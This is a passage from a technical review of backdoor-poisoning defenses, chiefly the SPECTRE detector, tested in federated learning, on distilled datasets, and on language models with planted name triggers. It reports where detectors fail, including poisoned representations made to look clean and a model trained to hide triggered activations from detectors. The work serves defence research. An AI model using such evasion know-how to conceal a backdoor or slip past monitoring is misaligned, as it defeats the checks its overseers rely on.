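| CIFAR-100 | 45% | 82.5% | 84.7% | 22.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 15% | 63.6% | 55.2% | 7.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45% | 62.8% | 68.3% | 15.2% |

SPECTRE alone failed in every row of the table. In a longer run of 12,000 rounds with only 3% malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate on EMNIST grew more slowly under SPECTRE than under the other existing defenses, but it still ended up near 100%. So although SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from a fixed CIFAR-10 dataset, it does not protect a model that trains continuously.

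The filter still contributes to the combined system. With 45% malicious clients on EMNIST, early stopping without a filter gave a poor trade-off between clean accuracy and attack success, while early stopping with SPECTRE came fairly close to the full system. The main model matters more when the data change. When Wang and colleagues cut images of four of the digits by 90% partway through training, the full system kept 99.7% clean accuracy with an attack success rate of 1.0%, while a version that used only the shadow model for predictions did much worse.

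The server knew the true share of malicious clients in these experiments, just as Hayase and colleagues knew the poison count in theirs. The system also depends on the quality of the data in the few rounds when the server fits the filter. In a simulation with 30% malicious clients on average, the attack success rate stayed below 5% as long as their share in those rounds was under 40%, but rose when their share was higher. Wang and colleagues also tested malicious clients that tried to make their poisoned representations resemble clean ones. The success rate stayed at about 7% or less, but only on the digits, the easiest of the four datasets.

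The server must also see each client's vector separately, which rules out *secure aggregation*, a privacy technique that reveals only the sum over all clients. As a partial substitute, clients can add random noise to what they send, and a moderate amount barely changed the results on the digits.

### Clients with different data

The results above come from clients with similar data. Real clients' data differs, so an honest client can look like an outlier. EMNIST allows a realistic test because its images come from thousands of people, each with their own handwriting and mix of digits. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the system, which differ in what each client sends to the server. The cells give the attack success rate when 15% and 45% of clients are malicious.

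| What each client sends | Clients with similar data | One writer per client |
|---|---|---|
| Every representation in the target class | Not reported | 1.1% / 5.3% |
| Average over the target class | 0.7% / 5.0% | 3.1% / 11.1% |
| Average over all its images | 2.2% / 13.4% | 57.2% / 73.6% |

Averaging over all images fails when clients' data differ. If ten of a client's hundred images are poisoned, they shift its overall average only a tenth as far as they shift its average for the target class. A client who writes many 4s and few 9s also has an unusual average, but for a harmless reason. In another test, the attack success rate against this version rose steadily from 2% when clients had similar data to 68% when each client held only four classes.

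The version that groups images by label has limits too. In one test, each honest client had one target-class image instead of ten, while each malicious client kept ten poisoned images. Only 15% of the clients were malicious, but their images made up 64% of the target class, and the attack success rate reached 74.6%. The honest clients' averages were also noisier because each came from a single image. A looser rule for early stopping lowered the attack success rate to 33.8% but reduced clean accuracy by about one percentage point.

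### Distilled datasets

*Dataset distillation* compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one. A typical distilled version of CIFAR-10 has 100 images, ten per class. A network can train on it in a fraction of the usual time, but ends up less accurate. Someone who buys a distilled dataset, or pays a service to make one, doesn't see what happened during the compression.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* examines a dishonest service that plants a backdoor in the synthetic images it produces, and tests SPECTRE and eight other defenses against it. The researchers ran SPECTRE only on the target class, which they filled with equal numbers of poisoned and clean distilled images, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The table shows how accurately SPECTRE told them apart for two network architectures and two distillation methods, DD (dataset distillation) and DC (dataset condensation).

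| Dataset | AlexNet, DD | AlexNet, DC | ConvNet, DD | ConvNet, DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | 60% | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| STL10 | 20% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 70% |

SPECTRE was perfect in two of the 16 settings and no better than guessing in eight. Its average was 61%. When the researchers plotted QUE scores for datasets made with DD, the poisoned images separated from the clean ones on SVHN but not on CIFAR-10. They conclude that SPECTRE is "not a reliable defense mechanism" against their attack.

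Every figure is a multiple of 10%, so each probably rests on ten or twenty images. If there were ten poisoned and ten clean images and SPECTRE flagged ten, random guessing would reach 70% or more about 9% of the time. The 70% on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that SPECTRE works there, but the two perfect scores are very unlikely to be luck.

SPECTRE was unlikely to do well here. Robust estimation needs a clean majority, and half of the tested images were poisoned. Twenty points also span at most 19 directions, so the defender can't estimate how clean data vary in the 20 to 100 dimensions that SPECTRE usually keeps. The distilled images are also synthetic, and nothing suggests that their representations form the single Gaussian cloud that the method assumes. But a buyer of distilled data faces the same conditions, so the result is fair for practical purposes.

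Two other detectors that look for poison in a dataset did worse. SCAn did not flag the target class in any of the 16 settings, and in 11 of them spectral signatures gave the poisoned images a lower average outlier score than the clean ones.

### Data without class labels

SPECTRE itself seems to have rarely been tested on text classifiers, code models or self-supervised image models (which learn from unlabeled pictures). The 2025 work on code models described earlier applied the spectral signatures defense instead. SPECTRE also relies on class labels, which is a more basic obstacle to using it on self-supervised models and on language models that write free text.

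Labels let the detector examine one class at a time, and the clean data within a class are fairly alike. If the defender pools all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the largest differences are between classes such as deer, trucks and ships. Whitening with a single covariance can't remove them, because the clean data form ten clusters instead of one. The poison's share of the data is also ten times smaller. The federated version that averaged over all of a client's images had a similar problem and worked only when every client had nearly the same mix of classes.

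A defender could cluster the data and treat each cluster as a class, but if a cluster consisted entirely of poison, the poison would look normal. Alternatively, the defender could replace the robust estimate with the covariance of a set of trusted examples, use it to whiten the untrusted data, and look for directions with excess variance. This gives up SPECTRE's main advantage, that it needs no clean data.

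Johnston and colleagues took this second route with two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one list, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from another. The names act as a trigger. The trusted data were easy questions with names from the first list. The test data were hard questions with new names from both lists, and the detector had to pick out the prompts that called for the faulty rule.

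The table shows the AUROC of the modified QUE score on five of the tasks, with the scores from all layers of the network combined.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.814 | 0.571 |

Llama's low scores on the last two tasks are weak evidence about the detector, because Llama never learned to behave differently for the two lists of names. Mistral didn't learn to do so for modular addition either, yet the score separated the two groups of prompts perfectly, so the detector must have responded to something other than the faulty behavior, perhaps the names themselves. On two tasks where Llama did learn the faulty rule, judging sentiment and comparing city populations, detectors of all kinds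 averaged close to chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks".

Their setting is also easier than SPECTRE's in one respect, because the unusual prompts were common in the test data. The QUE score finds directions that many outliers share, so it needs a batch that contains a fair number of them. The score could help screen a collection of stored prompts, but it can't be relied on to catch the first triggered prompt a deployed model receives.

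Tests on language models with planted backdoors suggest that a score related to SPECTRE's can also fail when the trigger is complex. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares a new detector with several that score internal activations, including the Mahalanobis distance, which corresponds to the QUE score with α = 0. When the trigger was simple and the model had learned it well, all of them reached an AUROC above 0.94. With a more complex trigger that depended on context, the Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance, even though the backdoor worked reliably.

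The QUE score might do better on the complex trigger if the signal lies along only a few directions. But if the triggered prompts don't differ from ordinary ones along any direction in the activations, reweighting the directions can't help. The same tests included a model trained with a penalty on any separation between triggered and clean activations, and every existing detector lost accuracy on it.
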